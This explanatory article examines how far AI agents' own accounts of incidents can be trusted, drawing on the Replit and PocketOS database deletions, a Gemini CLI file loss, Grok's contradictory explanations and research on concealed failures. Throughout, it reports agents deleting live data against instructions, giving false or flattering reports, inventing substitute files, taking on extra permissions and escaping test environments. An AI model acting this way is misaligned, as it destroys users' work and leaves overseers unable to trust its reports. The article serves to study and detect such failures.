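# Checking an AI system's own account of incidents

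## What is an AI system's own account of an incident?

An AI system's own account of an incident is whatever the system reports about an event in which it caused, allowed or detected harm, loss or unauthorised action. It may be an unrequested alert, a line in a nightly summary, or an answer to the question "what happened?". Companies now leave AI systems to run software, process orders and track property for hours at a time with no person following each step. When something goes wrong, the system's account is therefore often the first description of it, and sometimes the only one.

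### The Replit case

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who founded the online community SaaStr, spent over a hundred hours building an application on Replit, a coding platform where an AI agent writes and runs software based on the user's requests in plain English. On the ninth day, the application's live database was found empty.

PC Gamer's *'I destroyed months of your work in seconds' says AI coding tool* gives the agent's messages in order. The agent first reported that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin's last login. When Lemkin asked whether it had deleted the whole database without permission, the agent said yes, and that it had done so during a freeze, a period in which Lemkin had forbidden any changes. He then asked about a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, and the agent answered that the deletion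 was irreversible. The AI Incident Database's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025), an archived report from The Register, quotes Lemkin's post of 19 July, in which he said he had tried the rollback anyway and it had worked.

Sources other than the agent confirm that the data was deleted and could be restored. Lemkin saw his data disappear and come back. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, confirmed on 20 July that the agent had deleted data from the production database, which live users depend on. Soto (2025) had explained in May, before the incident, that every checkpoint saved the state of the database along with the code. That article, *Replit App History*, was written for Neon, the firm that supplies Replit's databases. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* quotes Replit's own quick-start guide to the same effect, so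 anyone who checked the guide could have caught the agent's error.

Other parts rest on Lemkin's word: the exact instructions, the number of warnings and the conversation itself. The Stack points out that he did not publish his full prompts or the whole sequence, and The Register wrote only that his screenshots appear to show Replit's output. Small details also differ between accounts. In SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, eleven warnings in capital letters concern the code freeze, but in The Register's report the same eleven follow a complaint about a database of 4,000 invented people. Fortune says Lemkin recovered the data "manually", but he wrote that the rollback worked. Human accounts therefore need checking too, though none of this makes Lemkin an unreliable witness.

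The rest comes from the agent alone, including the size of the loss. The figures of 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies appeared in one of its messages. SaaStr and Fortune both repeat them as fact, and neither mentions an independent count. The figures may well be right, but they came from the same run of messages as the false statement about the rollback.

Lemkin told Fortune that next time he would challenge what the agent told him. He may not have realised how little time he had to do so in this case. According to Soto, Neon typically kept a database's history for up to seven days. If Lemkin had believed the agent for much longer than that, the database might have become impossible to restore, as the agent had falsely said it already was.

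### The parties and the records

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, such as commands, web requests or machines, over many steps. It may hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent, and then depend on what the subagent reports back. The operator is the organisation or person that runs the system and answers for what it does. The developer is the company that trained the model, and is sometimes also the operator. In Lemkin's case, the operator was Replit, and the agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to The Stack. Lemkin was a customer, though if he had sold the application, he would have had to answer to his own customers for what the agent did to their data.

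A log is a record that software makes of events as they occur. For example, a database server can log every command it executes. A transcript is a step-by-step record of the inputs, reasoning, tool calls and tool results in an agent's run. The reasoning, called the chain of thought, is text that the model generates before it acts or answers. A monitor is a program or a second model that reads an agent's activity and raises alerts.

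A self-report is anything the system states about its own actions or about events under its care, whether volunteered or given on request. The agent's "yes" to Lemkin was a self-report, and so was the earlier message about something having cleared the data. Transcripts usually mix self-reports with other material, and it is useful to distinguish them. For example, if an agent issues a delete command and then describes what it has just done, the line with the command is a trace of the act, while the description is a self-report and can be wrong even when the trace is right.

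Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and operators keep complete, timestamped logs for every component of an agent. This includes the scaffolding, the code that passes the model's commands to its tools and returns the results. A fault in the scaffolding can mislead the model. If the scaffolding cuts off an error message, for example, the model never receives it, and its report of success will be wrong but consistent with the information it had.

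### That it happened, what happened, and why

The agent's messages to Lemkin ran together three claims that need different evidence: that something had happened, what had happened, and why.

An operator can find out whether anything happened by comparing the state of things before and after. They can query the live database and compare the result with a backup or, if the goods are physical, go and look. This doesn't require any knowledge of AI or the agent's account. In Lemkin's case, the missing data showed that something had happened before the agent confessed.

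An account of what happened covers the act, the actor, the time and the extent of the damage. The best evidence is a record from the affected system. A database server's log, for example, can show which command emptied the tables, when, and under whose credentials. Masad's post supports the agent's statement that it was responsible, but he did not describe the records behind his conclusion. The extent of the damage is often simpler to check. The agent claimed to have destroyed every version of the database, but a single attempt at a rollback disproved this.

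The reason is much harder to establish. The agent's own list of causes included that it had "panicked instead of thinking". Server logs don't record panic, and it is not clear what observation would confirm or refute it. Ezell and colleagues offer a more testable vocabulary. They look for causes in how developers built and instructed the system, in its circumstances (the task, the tools, the information within reach), and in "cognitive errors", meaning visible failures to observe, understand, decide or execute. They add that the term "cognitive error" does not assume a human-like mind.

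A chain of thought is better evidence than an explanation written afterwards in reply to an angry customer, because it may contain a false assumption that the model wrote down before it acted. But Ezell and colleagues caution that stated reasoning does not always match the process that produced the action, and that investigators may have to re-run the same version of the system under the same conditions.

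Replit did offer an explanation for the false statement about the rollback. TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding* quotes Masad as writing that the agent "didn't have access to the proper internal docs". Someone could test this claim by putting Lemkin's question to the agent with and without the documentation. Replit soon gave the agent access to the company's documentation, as its changelog entry *August 1, 2025* (2025) announces. The explanation seems incomplete, because an agent without the documentation could have answered that it did not know.

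The missing manual would explain why the agent didn't know the answer, but not why it gave a confident and detailed one. Explaining why models make such assertions requires looking at their training and inputs. NDTV quotes Masad's promise of a postmortem "to determine exactly what happened".

The deletion described in the confession was real, but the claim that it was irreversible was false, and the claim of panic cannot be checked. The tone was remorseful throughout, so it did not help Lemkin tell these claims apart.

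### Four outcomes

Setting what occurred beside what the system reported gives four outcomes that an operator has to deal with.

| Outcome | What occurred | What the system reported |
|---|---|---|
| True report | An incident | The incident, correctly |
| Missed incident | An incident | Nothing, or that all was well |
| False account | An incident | The incident, wrongly |
| False alarm | No incident | An incident |

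Another case, presumably the most common, is an uneventful run with nothing to report. It causes trouble only because it looks the same to the operator as a missed incident.

A case from the same month shows how an agent can miss an incident. Vanlightly's *Remediation* describes how a user asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line coding agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent proceeded as if it had succeeded. It moved the files one at a time to the nonexistent folder, which destroyed them. It then listed the contents of the old folder, found nothing there, and declared this stage of the work complete. A successful move would also have left the old folder empty, so this check could not detect the loss, whereas listing the new folder would have. The user noticed the loss himself. He later deleted his post, so Vanlightly, who had read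 the transcript, is now the main source for the case.

An AI system can give both true and false accounts of an incident in the same conversation. Lemkin's agent first sent a message that noted the loss but left out its own part in it. SaaStr calls this an attempt at concealment, but the agent might equally have failed to connect the empty tables with an earlier command. An outsider cannot tell which without the chain of thought. Either way, the account was false. When Lemkin asked directly, the agent truthfully reported the deletion, then immediately gave a false account of the chances of recovery.

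### How a system becomes the only witness

A system is the only witness to an event when nobody can check its account against an independent record. Operators seldom plan this. They give an agent the work to save time, so nobody watches it. The agent also keeps the record, since it is already handling the data. It then writes a summary, which people read instead of the transcript because a transcript can run to thousands of lines. A mistake in the work then passes into the record and from there into the summary, with no second source to check either against. Subagents add another step, since a lead agent that writes "all files transferred" may be repeating what a subagent wrote.

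Records can also be lost over time. Ezell and colleagues note that Anthropic, as of 2025, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and let some approved customers arrange for it to store nothing. An operator who starts asking questions in the sixth week may have only the system's summary left. An incident can also destroy the evidence of what was there before. In an unverified post, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, lifeof_jer describes a coding agent deleting a company's live database and its volume-level backups in a single call.

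Lemkin was never quite in this position, because Neon's saved history existed whatever the agent wrote about it, and Replit could see the platform for itself. But for a short while he treated the agent as his only source, which had much the same practical effect. A second record protects an operator only if somebody checks it and the system could not write, alter, withhold or select its contents.

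### An invented example: the warehouse

This example uses an invented warehouse that holds about 4,000 pallets for thirty client firms and runs through the night with a dozen people on site. An AI agent keeps the stock list and the list of who is in the building. Scanners at the dock doors and on the forklifts read the pallets' labels, and badge readers at two gates record people as they enter and leave. One subagent handles pallets and another handles people. The lead agent combines their results, corrects entries that look like misreadings, raises an alert when a pallet or a person is missing, and writes a shift report at six each morning. The warehouse company is the operator and licenses the model from a separate developer. The shift manager reads the report but rarely opens the transcript.

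One morning the report contains two entries. Pallet 2218, a load of machine parts, is missing. It was last scanned at dock door 3 at 02:10 and probably left on the wrong lorry. A contractor whose badge opened the north gate at 21:52 has not badged out and is not answering her phone.

The entry about the pallet contains all three claims. A search of the building could settle whether the pallet is gone. The claim that it went out through door 3 rests on one scan, in a list that the agent has authority to correct. The explanation that it went onto the wrong lorry is a guess. If the lorry's driver finds the pallet on board, the manager has a true report. If somebody stole it, or a forklift crushed it on a route that the agent had chosen, the report is a false account. If it is standing one bay along with a torn label, the report is a false alarm. If another pallet disappeared that night and the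 agent removed it from the list as a duplicate, the report has no line about it, and that is a missed incident.

The contractor may have walked out behind a colleague who held the gate open, or she may be lying injured between two racks. The badge list would look the same in both cases.

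## Why do AI systems misdescribe what they did?

When an operator asks an AI system what happened, the model writes its answer the way it writes everything else, a word or so at a time, from the text in front of it. The answer can be wrong because that text lacks the facts, the model has little access to its own processing, the question suggests a particular answer, or training rewarded reports of success. Several of these causes can contribute to one false report. Operators need to tell them apart because they bias reports in different directions, and a check that catches one kind of error may miss another.

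### Missing information

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and an agent that works for hours produces more than that. The software around the agent therefore compacts the history by replacing the original text with a summary written by a model. *Slipstream* (2026) describes this as a routine part of long runs. Many agents compact well before they run out of room, because models become less accurate as the text grows. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) explains that after a compaction, the model no longer receives anything the summary left out. The operator may still have the full transcript, but the model answers from the summary.

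In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how compaction, which replaces an agent's history with a summary, affects a user's instructions. They asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion and told it not to act until they said so. Once the history was long enough to trigger compaction, a scripted message told the agent to carry on, without giving permission to delete anything. The agent deleted emails in none of the 100 sessions before compaction and in 30 afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing, compared with 2 of the 25 where it survived. The missing instruction doesn't explain every deletion, since 13 sessions still ended in deletions when the researchers repeated it after compaction.

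The experiment counted deletions, not false reports, but one could easily lead to the other. In one session, the summary changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent then deleted ten. If the agent had reported "deleted ten emails as requested", the report would have been false but would have matched everything the model could still read.

The reasons for a decision can disappear in the same way. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) warns that a summary may drop the chain of thought behind earlier decisions. Goals and progress tend to survive because the agent can reread its files, but some rules exist only in the conversation and can be lost. If an operator asks in the sixth hour about a decision from the second hour, the model may give a reason it has put together on the spot.

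Subagents add more gaps, since they usually return a short result rather than all of their work. *Lost in Delegation* (2026), which examines search systems where one model hands queries to another, found errors passing both ways. Lead models added details that nobody had given them. When GPT-5 added the medium of a work to queries about books newer than its training data, only 4–6% of those additions were correct. In the other direction, a subagent guessed "1913" and the lead model gave that as its final answer.

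The agent shortens the account again when it writes its report. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) examined coding sessions in which the median session had 59 actions and the median report contained four claims. A report that short will leave out most of what the agent did, even if every line is true.

### Limited access to its own processing

A model may be unable to explain an action even when it can read the whole transcript. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives a small example. Researchers examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59, and found two parallel paths, one that estimated the sum and one that worked out its last digit exactly. Together these gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

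The model answered correctly but described its method incorrectly. Anthropic suggests that this happened because the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to find its own way of doing arithmetic.

On a harder problem, finding the cosine of a large number, Claude sometimes claimed to have run a calculation that the researchers found no trace of. This is weaker evidence than the addition example, because Anthropic acknowledges that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, so the researchers may have missed a calculation that did take place.

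*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such errors are to be expected. A model generates an explanation by the same process as any other output, with no separate channel carrying information about how it reached the first answer. Researchers can test whether models have any knowledge of their own internal workings, and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did so in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025).

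Lindsey tested whether models could detect changes to their own activations, the large arrays of numbers that represent what a model is processing. He recorded the activation pattern for a word such as "bread", added it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. Because he knew which word he had injected, he could check the answer. With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials. The publicly released models never falsely reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected.

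These conditions are favourable because the prompt specified what the model should look for. After an incident, an operator often doesn't know what to ask about. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection.

In another experiment, Lindsey forced a random word into the model's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Normally the model called the word an accident. If he had also planted the matching internal pattern earlier in the conversation, the model was more likely to say it had intended the word and to give a reason for choosing it. Its answer therefore depended on its earlier internal state, but the reason was made up. An agent asked "did you mean to delete that?" could likewise give an answer that depends on its earlier internal state but includes an invented reason.

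Two follow-ups in 2026 reached different conclusions. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) repeated the injection test on models whose weights are public. It found that the ability appears only after the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, and that part of this training also suppresses it. When the researchers disabled the mechanism behind refusals in Gemma3-27B, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false claims rose from zero to 7.3%. They suspect that models learn to deny having inner states and that this denial hides a real ability.

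Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, question what the models are detecting. They added trials in which they left the activations unchanged but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some word. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had both reproduced Lindsey's pattern, often reported an injection in these trials too. When the researchers added "the text was manipulated" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. On this evidence, a model may detect that something is odd without identifying its own processing as the source.

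Both sets of results could be right, since a system can be good at noticing irregularities and bad at identifying them. But operators want to know why a model ran a command an hour earlier, and the injection tests don't measure whether it can explain that. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of this research, concludes that models can have such access for some tasks under favourable conditions, but not universally or reliably.

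People can also be wrong about why they did something. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson, whose participants confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes.

### Pressure from the questioner

On 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, in nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* describes what happened, largely from the account of the company's founder, Jer Crane, who posts as lifeof_jer. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test copy of the software when it hit a problem with its login credentials. It found a digital key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a block of storage at Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider. That storage also held the live data.

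Crane writes that the agent, "when asked to explain itself", wrote a confession listing the safety rules it had broken. The agent admitted that it had guessed instead of verifying and had run a destructive action without being asked.

Much of this can be checked. Railway told Live Science that it had restored the data, which supports the claim that the data had been deleted. According to Crane, the rules were in the project's configuration, so anyone with that file could compare them with the agent's commands. But the line "I didn't understand what I was doing before doing it" is as hard to check as the Replit agent's claim that it panicked.

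The confession also leaves out two causes that Crane listed. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups so close to the database that they were deleted too. A manager who read only the confession would miss both faults, which are probably easier to fix than a model's tendency to guess. Crane's first post also didn't settle how much was lost. He was rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails, but Railway also held disaster backups. 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* reports that Crane and Railway both confirm the data was recovered.

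Live Science raises the possibility of sycophancy, the tendency of models to give users what they seem to want. The PocketOS case can't settle whether this explains the agent's confession, because the agent had done a good deal wrong and the press reports don't give the exact wording of Crane's question. To find out whether an accusation alone can produce a confession, researchers need a case in which an agent is accused over an action that wasn't wrong.

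*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tests whether agents wrongly accept blame and damage sound work. In one case, a company's logs correctly go to a new server because the old one has shut down. After a notice reports some losses at the new server, an engineer asks the agent to make the logs arrive reliably. MiniMax-M3 kept the new server. MiniMax-M2.7 told its subagent to switch back to the old one, and the subagent did so and then verified the dead server as the live target. The rate of "confessed destructive correction", which roughly means accepting the blame and damaging sound work, was about 28% for MiniMax-M3 and 45% for MiniMax-M2.7. The results cover only two models from one developer, but they show that a confession can be false and that acting on it can cause another incident.

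AI systems may misdescribe what they did because they work backwards from the answer they think is expected. When Anthropic researchers gave Claude a hard mathematical problem with an incorrect hint about the answer, Claude sometimes invented steps that would lead to the hinted answer. An accusation is a similar hint, because the model can infer from it which conclusion the person expects and write an account that reaches it.

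Even a neutral question puts some pressure on a model, because it asks for an answer. On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Users asked Grok why, and Gizmodo (2025) counted at least three contradictory replies. According to AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025), Grok linked the suspension to its statements accusing Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* reports that Grok blamed a breach of X's rules on hateful conduct, but also denied the suspension and said a screenshot of it was an old one from July.

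X gave no official explanation. Musk called the suspension a "dumb error", and *Why Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Was Suspended On X?* (Amin, 2025) reports that he also said Grok didn't know the reason. This seems likely, because X had suspended the account and nothing in these reports suggests that Grok could read X's records of the decision. Grok could have answered that it didn't know. Because many people asked, the contradictions between its answers showed that it was guessing. A user who asked only once would have seen one confident explanation and had no reason to doubt it.

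### Training that rewards apparent success

Developers train models partly by scoring their output and adjusting the models to score higher. The scorer may be a person, a test or another model. If it reads an agent's report but can't see whether the files arrived, "All files transferred" earns the same score whether it is true or false, and probably a higher one than "I could not create the folder". Over many thousands of tasks, this training would favour reports that claim success, without anyone intending it. To test this properly, a developer would have to train the same model twice, once with a scorer that checks the facts and once with one that doesn't, and compare the reports.

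The errors lean the way this argument predicts. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classified 235 false claims, 69.3% of its collection, as overstating success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, uploaded its work to the wrong place and reported "Done". In another, an agent raised a default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything, but the page still requested 100. *When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) found errors in both directions in 56 trials where agents had to complete a change by a deadline. The agents accepted 21 of the 23 failures as successes and made no completion report for 9 of the 33 successes.

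However, there is a simpler explanation for this tendency. An agent that wrongly believes its work is unfinished keeps going and will often discover the mistake, while one that wrongly believes it has finished stops and writes the report. Final reports will therefore contain more of the second mistake, even if agents make both equally often. Before 20 of the 21 false reports in the deadline trials, the agent had checked the state of the system at least once. That looks more like stopping too early than like indifference to the facts, though it doesn't rule out that training contributed.

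A model may also deliberately conceal what it did, giving a false or partial account to serve some goal even though it has the correct information. Anthropic describes an experiment in which researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, catering to the biases of the models that score other models in training. The model was reluctant to reveal the goal when asked directly, but the researchers could find signs of it in its activations. The experiment shows that a model can withhold a goal, but because the researchers put the goal there, it doesn't show how often ordinary training leads to such concealment. Lindsey notes that a model with better knowledge of its own states could report more honestly but might also be better at deceiving.

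### Scattered errors and errors that favour the system

Missing information mostly produces errors in no consistent direction. If a subagent's result arrives incomplete, the warehouse agent may list a pallet as missing when it is on the shelf, or as present when it is gone. Compaction is a partial exception. Its summaries tend to keep the goal and drop the restrictions, so an agent is more likely to overlook its breaches than its achievements.

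A model with limited access to its own processing tends to give the explanation that people would usually give, which may or may not flatter it. Claude, for example, gained nothing by describing the schoolbook method. Under pressure, a model tends to say what the questioner seems to expect, even if that means a false confession that makes it look worse. Only rewards for apparent success, deliberate concealment and the habit of stopping too early consistently produce accounts that favour the model.

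The direction of the errors matters because people are more likely to check reports of a problem than reports that all is well. Suppose that 20 entries in the warehouse's list of 4,000 pallets are wrong. If the errors go in both directions, perhaps ten pallets that the agent lists as missing are on the shelves, and ten that it lists as present are gone. A manager who checks only the pallets listed as missing will find ten errors and learn that the list is unreliable. If all 20 errors favour the system, each is a lost pallet listed as present. The same manager will find no errors and will trust the list more than before.

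To catch errors like this, the manager has to check a random sample of the entries where nothing seems wrong. A check of 100 pallets has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the 20, and a check of 600 has about a 96% chance.

Asking the system again takes less effort, and it works reasonably well for scattered errors, which show up as contradictions, as they did with Grok. It works badly when the errors are consistent, because the system may give the same wrong answer each time. A second copy of the same model had the same training, so its agreement adds little evidence. Even an outside check can fail if it is done at the wrong time. In deletion trials reported in *When the Consumer Is an Agent*, the agents accepted 12 of 16 failures as successes, and a separate check of the system's state at the time of the report still passed 9.

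An operator seldom knows in advance which cause applies. Random checks against a record that the agent can't influence will catch both kinds of error, whereas repeated questioning may miss the favourable ones entirely. Random checks take more time, because somebody has to check shelves where nobody has reported a problem, but they are safer where a missed loss would be serious.

### Is a false report a lie?

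People who have lost data to an agent sometimes write that it lied to them. On the stricter view, lying means saying something you believe is false in order to deceive. Those who hold this view can point to an agent that lost a fact in compaction. It made a mistake, and calling it a liar would send the operator looking for a motive when the fault is in the summary. Some also doubt that models have beliefs or intentions in the relevant sense. Live Science is close to this position when it describes the PocketOS confession as text generated from patterns rather than from an understanding of the consequences.

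Others hold that a false report is a lie if it serves the system's goal. They can argue that nobody observes intentions directly, in people or in machines, and that a customer who relied on the report suffers the same loss whether or not the system meant to deceive. But this definition may cover too much. If an agent's goal is to finish tasks, every mistaken "done" serves it, even from an agent that had no way of knowing the task was unfinished. A defender could also require that the false reports be common when they help the agent and rare otherwise.

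Some false statements fit neither definition well. Anthropic describes Claude's claim to have calculated a cosine as "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for giving an answer without caring whether it is true. That term also seems to fit the Replit agent's false statement about the rollback better, because the statement did not obviously serve any goal the agent had.

Under both views, an operator should first check whether the truth was in the model's context when it wrote the false report, which a complete transcript can show. If the fact was absent, the operator should look at the summaries, the subagents' results and the tools. If it was present, the two views require different evidence. To prove intent, the operator would need some sign that the model had registered the fact and meant to mislead, and an operator who can't inspect the activations usually has only the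 chain of thought. A pattern of false reports that serve the agent is easier to look for, because the operator can compare the reports from many runs with its own records.

Whether the agent was mistaken or deceptive, it may have left other false entries, so the operator should stop relying on the rest of that run's reports until someone has checked them. The incident record can leave out that judgment and state what is known, for example that the agent listed pallet 2218 as present at 02:30, twenty minutes after it had received a scan showing an empty shelf.

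## How often do AI agents hide failures, and does honesty training help?

Nobody can directly count hidden failures in ordinary use, because a well-hidden failure looks like a success. Researchers therefore break a tool or remove a file to cause failures, then count how often the agent's report omits them. The rates range from 0% to 97.5%, depending on the model and the task. Training models to admit what they did has produced large improvements in tests, mostly on misbehaviour that someone could confirm once the model pointed it out.

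### Broken tools and missing files

*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks that none of them could complete as asked. For example, an agent had to answer a question from a file, but the researchers had disabled the tool that opens it. The tasks came from fields such as medicine, law and economics. The instructions didn't encourage lying, and the researchers removed any warnings against making things up.

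They call the behaviour "agentic upward deception", by analogy with employees who mislead their superiors. Their definition uses a function Φ, which takes the user's goal and an account of the run, and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. Deception occurs when Φ(final report, goal) > Φ(transcript, goal), meaning that the report implies success but the transcript shows failure.

The definition doesn't mention intent, so an agent that misunderstood an error message would also count. But some transcripts show that the agent had the correct information. In one case, the agent looked for the dose of a blood-thinning drug, logged "Dose found: None", then gave the user a specific dose with a plausible explanation.

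The researchers used GPT-5 to judge whether each response disclosed the problem. The percentages are multiples of 2.5, which is consistent with 40 tasks of each type.

| What went wrong | What counted as concealment | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File-reading tool disabled | Failure not reported | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 62.5% | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File lacked the answer | Gap not reported | 55% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 76.4% | 90% (Kimi K2) |
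| File unreadable, similar file beside it | Answer taken from the similar file without saying so | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 53.6% | 90% (GLM-4.5) |
| No download tool | Failure not reported | 30% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 72.0% | 97.5% (Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
| No download tool | Invented file saved as the real one | 5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5) | 22.3% | 42.5% (Kimi K2) |
| File did not exist online | Failure not reported | 0% (GPT-5) | 60.7% | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |
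| File did not exist online | Invented file saved as the real one | 0% (GPT-5) | 45% | 70% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

The invented files are probably the most dangerous result for an operator. An agent that couldn't download a policy report or a set of medical records sometimes wrote the document itself, saved it under the requested name, and then analysed it. Anyone who later checked the agent's answer against the file would find that the two matched.

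Another measure is how often agents invented an answer to a follow-up question that depended on the missing file. It averages 97.2% for the missing tool and 90.3% for the nonexistent file. These rates seem to cover only runs in which the agent had already hidden the failure, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 100% with the missing tool although it had hidden only 30% of those download failures. Agents that hid the failure therefore seem to have nearly always invented an answer too.

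GPT-5 got its zeros even though it often wrote a substitute file, because it labelled the file as synthetic and Guo and colleagues counted any such hint as honest. They suggest that OpenAI's specific training against deception explains the result. If so, the training didn't generalise very far, because GPT-5 still hid 62.5% of the failures when the file-reading tool was disabled. GPT-5 also judged all the models' responses, including its own.

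With 40 tasks of each type, a small difference between models, such as five percentage points, means little. GPT-4.1's 27.5% is 11 runs out of 40, with a standard 95% interval of about 16% to 43%. Kimi K2's 39 out of 40 is clearly higher.

All 11 models date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released newer versions of most of them. The rates show what agents of that generation did with a broken tool, but an operator can't infer from them what a model from late 2026 would do.

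### What changes the rate

Guo and colleagues repeated parts of the test with different instructions on three models that had done badly (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5). Many of the original tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers removed this requirement, concealment fell by 22.5 to 40 percentage points.

An operator can apply this by adding a "not checked" option to the warehouse's stock form, which takes almost no work. If the form accepts only "present" or "missing", a subagent with a broken scanner can't record that it didn't check an item.

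The researchers also removed the second task that had followed each download, so the agent had only the download to report. Silence about the failure fell from 90% to 70% for DeepSeek and from 90% to 76.3% for Kimi K2, but hardly at all for GLM-4.5. The share of runs with an invented file didn't fall for any of the three models.

Telling the agents to report problems and not to guess had a larger effect. Concealment fell from 63.8% to 25% for DeepSeek, from 83.3% to 50% for Kimi K2 and from 77.5% to 30% for GLM-4.5. The paper's abstract calls these reductions "limited", which understates them. Operators should add such an instruction, but these agents still hid between a quarter and a half of the failures when given it.

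In most of these tasks, the agent received an error message. *AgentCheck* (2026) compared five agents on 120 scenarios with faulty tools and found that all five did worst on faults that produce no error, such as stale, empty or contradictory data. The strongest agent handled 29 of 40 such scenarios well, and the weakest handled 13. When asked for India's current population, three of the five gave a 2011 census figure that the researchers had planted. These agents hadn't noticed a failure, so they weren't hiding one, and an instruction to report problems probably wouldn't have helped.

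### Newer models and stronger temptations

*DecepEval* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine more recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each of its 1,532 tasks has a neutral version with ordinary instructions and an induced version with the same facts and tools. The induced version adds one of four conditions: pressure (a missed deadline may mean replacement), an incentive (such as a ranking), an opportunity (nobody will check what the agent reports), or a conflict between the facts and what the user wants.

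The agents' prompts and tool results contained the facts, so ignorance is a less likely explanation for a false statement. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, decided whether each run was deceptive.

| Type of task | Neutral version | Induced version |
|---|---|---|
| Using tools and reporting the results | 2.2% to 23.8% | 27.1% to 80.6% |
| Writing and testing code | 1.6% to 22.2% | 10.7% to 68.1% |
| Long tasks with changing facts | 1.5% to 58.3% | 47.8% to 99.6% |

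The long tasks are the closest to the warehouse case. The agent records something, new information shows that the record was wrong, and the agent has to correct it. Even in the neutral version, Claude Opus 5 was deceptive in 58.3% of these runs, and three other models were deceptive in more than half. The rate was 1.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.1% for Grok 4.5. With an inducement added, Grok 4.5's rate rose to 99.6%, the highest of any model. Its low rate under ordinary instructions was therefore a poor guide to how it would behave when it had something to gain from a false report.

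Incentives generally led to more deception than threats did. In the tool-use tasks, incentives produced the highest rates for eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the lowest for seven. When Xu and colleagues raised the number of inducements from one to four for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% to 19.3% and refusals rose from 24.2% to 57%. This is probably because four inducements at once look like manipulation, while a single incentive looks like ordinary work. They tested only this model and added the inducements in one fixed order, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

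Real operators create some of these conditions unintentionally. A manager who rewards morning reports that show no problems but never reads the transcript gives the agent both an incentive and an opportunity to hide failures.

### Incidents inside AI companies

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI systems, access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information for its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent* describes 44 incidents in the report in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents broke out of test environments or gave themselves extra permissions, and some fabricated results or tried to hide what they had done.

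The 44 incidents in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) came from published documents such as system cards (developers' reports on new models), private reports by the companies, and METR's own tests. METR scored each incident on two scales. "Overreach" measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted. "Deceptiveness" measures what it did to avoid detection, such as lying to users or erasing evidence. An incident can score high on one scale and low on the other, so not all 44 involve false reports by the agent.

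METR concluded that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete them or appear to have completed them. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken extreme steps to gain lasting power. This fits the benchmark results, in which agents hid failures mostly to make the work look finished.

The 44 incidents are better evidence than benchmark results that agents conceal things during real work, though some of them also came from tests. They can't show how often this happens, because METR didn't divide them by the number of runs and a list of known incidents leaves out every case in which the concealment worked.

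### Why the rates cannot be compared

In 2025 the average agent hid 60.7% of failures when a file didn't exist online. The average for the 2026 models in DecepEval's neutral tool-use tasks is about 10%. The two tests differ in almost every respect and no model appears in both, so the lower figure doesn't show that agents have become more honest.

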